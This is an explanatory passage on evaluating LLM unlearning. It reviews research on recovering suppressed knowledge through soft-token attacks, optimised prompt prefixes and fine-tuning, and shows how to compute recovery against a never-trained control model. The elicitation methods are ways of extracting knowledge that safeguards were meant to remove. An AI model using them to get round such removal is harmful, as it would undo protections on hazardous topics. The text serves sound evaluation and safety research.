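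If a developer claims only that a certain set of prompts won't make the model mention apple trees, any mention refutes the claim, wherever the content came from. If the developer claims that steering has removed the topic, the source matters, because a model that never learned about apple trees could still summarise an article about them in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) trained models on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. The models still did well on questions about that subject when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer.

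### Optimised inputs that can produce any text

Soft tokens are the optimised input embeddings described earlier. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they can be used to audit unlearning. If unlearning works, an unlearned model should need more soft tokens to produce an answer than a model that still has the knowledge.

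The researchers tested this on TOFU's fictitious authors. For each question, they optimised soft tokens for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the exact answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The original Llama 2 model is a good control because Meta released it before anyone had invented these authors.

| Llama 2 model | Average number of soft tokens needed |
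|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Trained, then unlearned with one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the models are equally easy to attack, since the number of tokens varied widely between questions. But the never-trained model also produced the answers, even though it had no knowledge of the authors to recover.

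Chen and colleagues then used soft tokens to make models write random strings. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A random string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains 150 × log₂ 94, or about 983 bits of information. A soft token for these models consists of 4,096 numbers, which can easily hold that much information.

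The result is decisive against attacks that optimise a separate input for each known answer. It is weaker evidence against attacks in which one input has to work for many questions, including some not used in the optimisation, but those attacks can mislead too. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 separate questions to optimise a shared change to the models' activations. The change was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the researchers scored the text of each answer without showing the options. They suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

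### Fine-tuning and prompts that add information

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) looks for the same problem in fine-tuning and in ordinary text prompts. Some fine-tuning results are hard to explain unless the model still had the knowledge. In one result the paper cites, a model scored 29.9% on hazardous biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning it on just five samples of material it was meant to retain raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, and five samples could hardly have taught it hundreds of facts.

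Larger fine-tuning sets can raise a model's scores even when it has no hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is a small model that predates TOFU and had never been trained on these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset. For instance, if correct answers tend to be longer, a model can learn to choose long answers. Each author has ten questions, so the training and test questions are fully independent only if the researchers split them by author.

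Fine-tuning can also fail to recover knowledge the model still has. Feng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to make one model unlearn knowledge and longer texts to do the same with another, then fine-tuned each on both formats. Knowledge tended to return after fewer samples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know how the developer suppressed apple trees could choose the wrong format and conclude that the topic is gone.

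For text prompts, the researchers studied an attack that optimises a prefix of 100 tokens and puts it before every question. In earlier work, this attack had reached nearly 55% accuracy on a set of just under 1,300 biology questions, using fewer than ten samples to optimise the prefix. Feng and colleagues compared the information in that many four-option answers with the amount that the prefix could hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

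Answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Prefix: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix is therefore long enough to hold the answers, but its length doesn't show that it holds them. The optimiser had direct access to the answers to only ten questions, which amount to 20 bits. Other information could still have entered through the original model, because the attack favours prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's.

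In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology questions, then used seven of those questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary Llama model, its accuracy on the whole set rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the prefix carried knowledge over from the overtrained copy. It may instead have helped the model use biology it already knew, or made it better at multiple-choice questions. A second prefix, optimised on a copy that hadn't learned the answers, would help separate these explanations. But the ordinary model hadn't undergone unlearning, so a gain of 14 points after such an attack doesn't by itself show that unlearning has failed.

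### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

There are at least two ways to score a multiple-choice question. One shows the model all four options and takes the letter with the highest probability. The other takes the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability per token:

score(a) = (1/|a|) log P(a | q)

Here q is the question, a is the text of an answer, and |a| is its length in tokens.

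With the optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when its answers were scored by letter but only 26.3% when they were scored by text. Feng and colleagues describe the text score in one place as open-ended generation and in another as a comparison of answer probabilities. Guessing gives 25% when the model chooses among four texts but almost nothing when it has to write the answer, so the meaning of the 26.3% depends on which description is correct. They report, however, that the prefix improved the text score very little. Fine-tuning gave a similar split. Letter scores returned to about their original level, but text scores did not, particularly after unlearning with NPO.

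A model may recognise the right answer to a multiple-choice question without being able to produce it, or the attack may have improved only the model's choice of letter. A developer who wants to keep apple trees out of a chatbot's responses should therefore give more weight to written answers than to multiple-choice ones.

Feng and colleagues also tested a measure of memorisation called the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it exactly. If an 8-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence about apple trees, the ratio is 2.5. A high ratio suggests that the model supplied most of the content, because a prompt much shorter than the text has little room for it. The ratio would be meaningless for soft tokens, since a single one can encode a long random string.

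The researchers used three methods to search for short prompts that made unlearned models answer hazardous biology questions. The table compares the success rates with those of the original model.

| What the model had to do | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the correct letter to the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Prefer the correct letter to every other token | Much lower | Much lower |
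| Write the correct answer | Lower | Higher |

Depending on the task, NPO seems to have done very little, worked well, or made the knowledge easier to extract. The median compression ratio for written answers was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU, so by this measure NPO made the answers harder to extract.

The paper recommends that testers set and disclose a limit on how much information an attack may add, and that they report results for every answer format. It describes its own ways of measuring added information as rough. Evidence that a model still has a text memorised should count as showing that unlearning failed, but a negative result proves nothing. The experiments cover few unlearning methods and only academic benchmarks. They show that common tests can overstate or understate unlearning, which supports the word "inconclusive" in the title but doesn't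 show that the methods that failed those tests worked.

### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that makes it harder for fine-tuning to teach the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

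I(U(θ); Y) = 0

After unlearning, the weights would contain no information about which answer had been true. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by dividing the unlearned facts at random into two groups, fine-tuning on one and testing on the other. For example, a tester could fine-tune a model on the years in which nurseries introduced 400 apple varieties, then ask about 100 others. The year for one variety doesn't reveal the year for another, so a large improvement on the held-out varieties suggests that the model still had those facts.

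In their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each test group had 157 questions and the fine-tuning group had 628. They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested.

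The design depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with a dataset of random names and birth years. They fine-tuned a model that had never learned any of these birthdays on one part of the dataset and tested it on the rest. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Phi-1.5's improvement on the TOFU questions shows why this check is necessary, even for facts about invented people.

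Small flaws in the data can change the conclusion. An early version of the birthday dataset included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. With that version, fine-tuning seemed to recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers replaced them, fine-tuning could no longer recover most of the information for two of the three methods.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They trained the first half of a model's layers on birthdays until accuracy reached 98%, then made the model unlearn the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering some facts might not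 recover the rest.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the topic

Held-out facts prevent fine-tuning from teaching the answers directly, but they don't measure how much a model can gain from guessing or from practice with the test format. Measuring that requires a comparison model that never learned the topic. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), also uses such a model as the reference point for ideal unlearning.

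O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 terms associated with hazardous biology. These made up 8% to 9% of the training documents. The table shows the scores before any attack.

| Model | All multiple-choice questions | Questions with shortcuts | Remaining questions | Answer text, options not shown |
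|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The questions with shortcuts are the 405 that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the full set. A tester who assumed that a model without the relevant knowledge scores 25% would credit the filtered model with about 15 points of knowledge, but most or all of those points may come from shortcuts and general biology.

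To test whether the filtered models were less used to multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained an unfiltered model and a more lightly filtered one on nearly 99,000 such questions about other subjects. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap between them.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about hazardous biology. They expected the scores to fall, but the scores often rose. Hidden knowledge could hardly explain the gains. The documents weren't supposed to contain correct answers either, so the researchers suspect that biological vocabulary helped the models use shortcuts in the questions.

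For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models on the same 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject. Some of the unfiltered models had first undergone circuit breaking, which suppresses a subject by training the model to scramble its activations when the subject comes up. Even after 10,000 steps, the filtered models had regained less knowledge than the circuit-broken ones. The researchers also fine-tuned both kinds on general Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The general text therefore didn't teach the subject, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

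Filtered models are imperfect controls, because the filter probably missed some relevant text and it also removed some harmless biology. They are also expensive. The pretraining runs for this project came under a computing contract worth $476,000. Invented facts are cheaper, since any model that hasn't been taught them can serve as the control. But suppression may work differently on facts added by brief fine-tuning. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two unlearning methods held up much better on invented birthdays than on knowledge from the original training.

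### Calculating how much was recovered

Suppose a developer has 200 held-out multiple-choice questions about apple trees and three models: the original, a suppressed version, and a control that was never trained on the topic. The developer gives all three the same fine-tuning on other apple-tree facts and gets these invented results:

| Model | Accuracy before elicitation | Accuracy after elicitation |
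|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Suppressed | 30% | 65% |
| Never trained on apple trees | 30% | 45% |

Suppression lowered accuracy by 50 points, and elicitation restored 35 of them. The same elicitation raised the control's accuracy by 15 points, although the control had nothing to recover. Only the other 20 points are evidence that knowledge survived suppression. If the developer reported that 70% of the lost knowledge came back, that figure would wrongly include the 15 points.

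Dividing those 20 points by the original loss of 50 would understate the recovery. Even a suppressed model that returned to 80% would be only 35 points above the control. The calculation should therefore compare all three models after elicitation:

(suppressed − control) / (original − control) = (65 − 45) / (80 − 45) = 20/35 ≈ 57%

The result is 0% if the suppressed model does no better than the control and 100% if it does as well as the original. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would instead be 65/80, or 81%. Even the control would get 45/80, or 56%, by that measure, so a rate well above zero doesn't necessarily mean that any knowledge survived.

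With 200 questions, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points if we treat the two scores as independent. A report should give that margin as well as the 57%.

The result also depends on how long fine-tuning continues. Suppose the scores above came after 100 steps, and the developer also tested the models earlier and later:

| Fine-tuning steps | Suppressed | Never trained | Difference |
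|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 10 | 58% | 31% | 27 points |
| 100 | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 79% | 77% | 2 points |

The suppressed model's rapid early improvement is the clearest sign that it still had the knowledge. After 10,000 steps, both it and the control have learned to do well on the test, so their final scores are little help in telling whether fine-tuning recovered the suppressed model's knowledge or taught it again. Some suppression methods are designed to slow fine-tuning, so a suppressed model could learn more slowly than the control even if it still has the knowledge.

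The same comparison works for prompt searches and optimised inputs, but the tester should run a new search on each model because prompts fitted to the suppressed model may not suit the control. Reusing them could make the control's score too low and the apparent recovery too high.

### When the answer can be inferred

Deeb and Roger limit their definition to questions whose answers nobody could realistically guess. Much of what people know about apple trees doesn't qualify, because a model that has read about pears can infer that apple trees blossom in spring, that growers graft them onto rootstocks, and that winter is a good time to prune. If a steered model gives this information in response to a clever prompt, the response alone doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

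A control model that was never trained on the topic helps only if its related knowledge matches the suppressed model's. A filter that removes every document mentioning apples will also remove much of what was written about pears and orchards. The control will then infer too little about apple trees, and the calculation will overstate how much knowledge of them survived in the suppressed model. If the filter is too narrow, the control will learn about apple trees from passing mentions, and the calculation will understate how much survived.

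The control may be no help for topics that don't depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model from another project that had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After a few examples in the prompt, it complied with harmful requests more readily than an unfiltered model did. They suggest that filtering works for specific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general ways of responding.

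The developer can reduce the ambiguity by choosing questions that the control answers no better than chance, such as the year a nursery introduced a variety. A high score on those questions after elicitation is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. A low score is weaker evidence that the rest of the topic is gone, because a system that can't date any variety may still be able to explain how to graft an apple tree.
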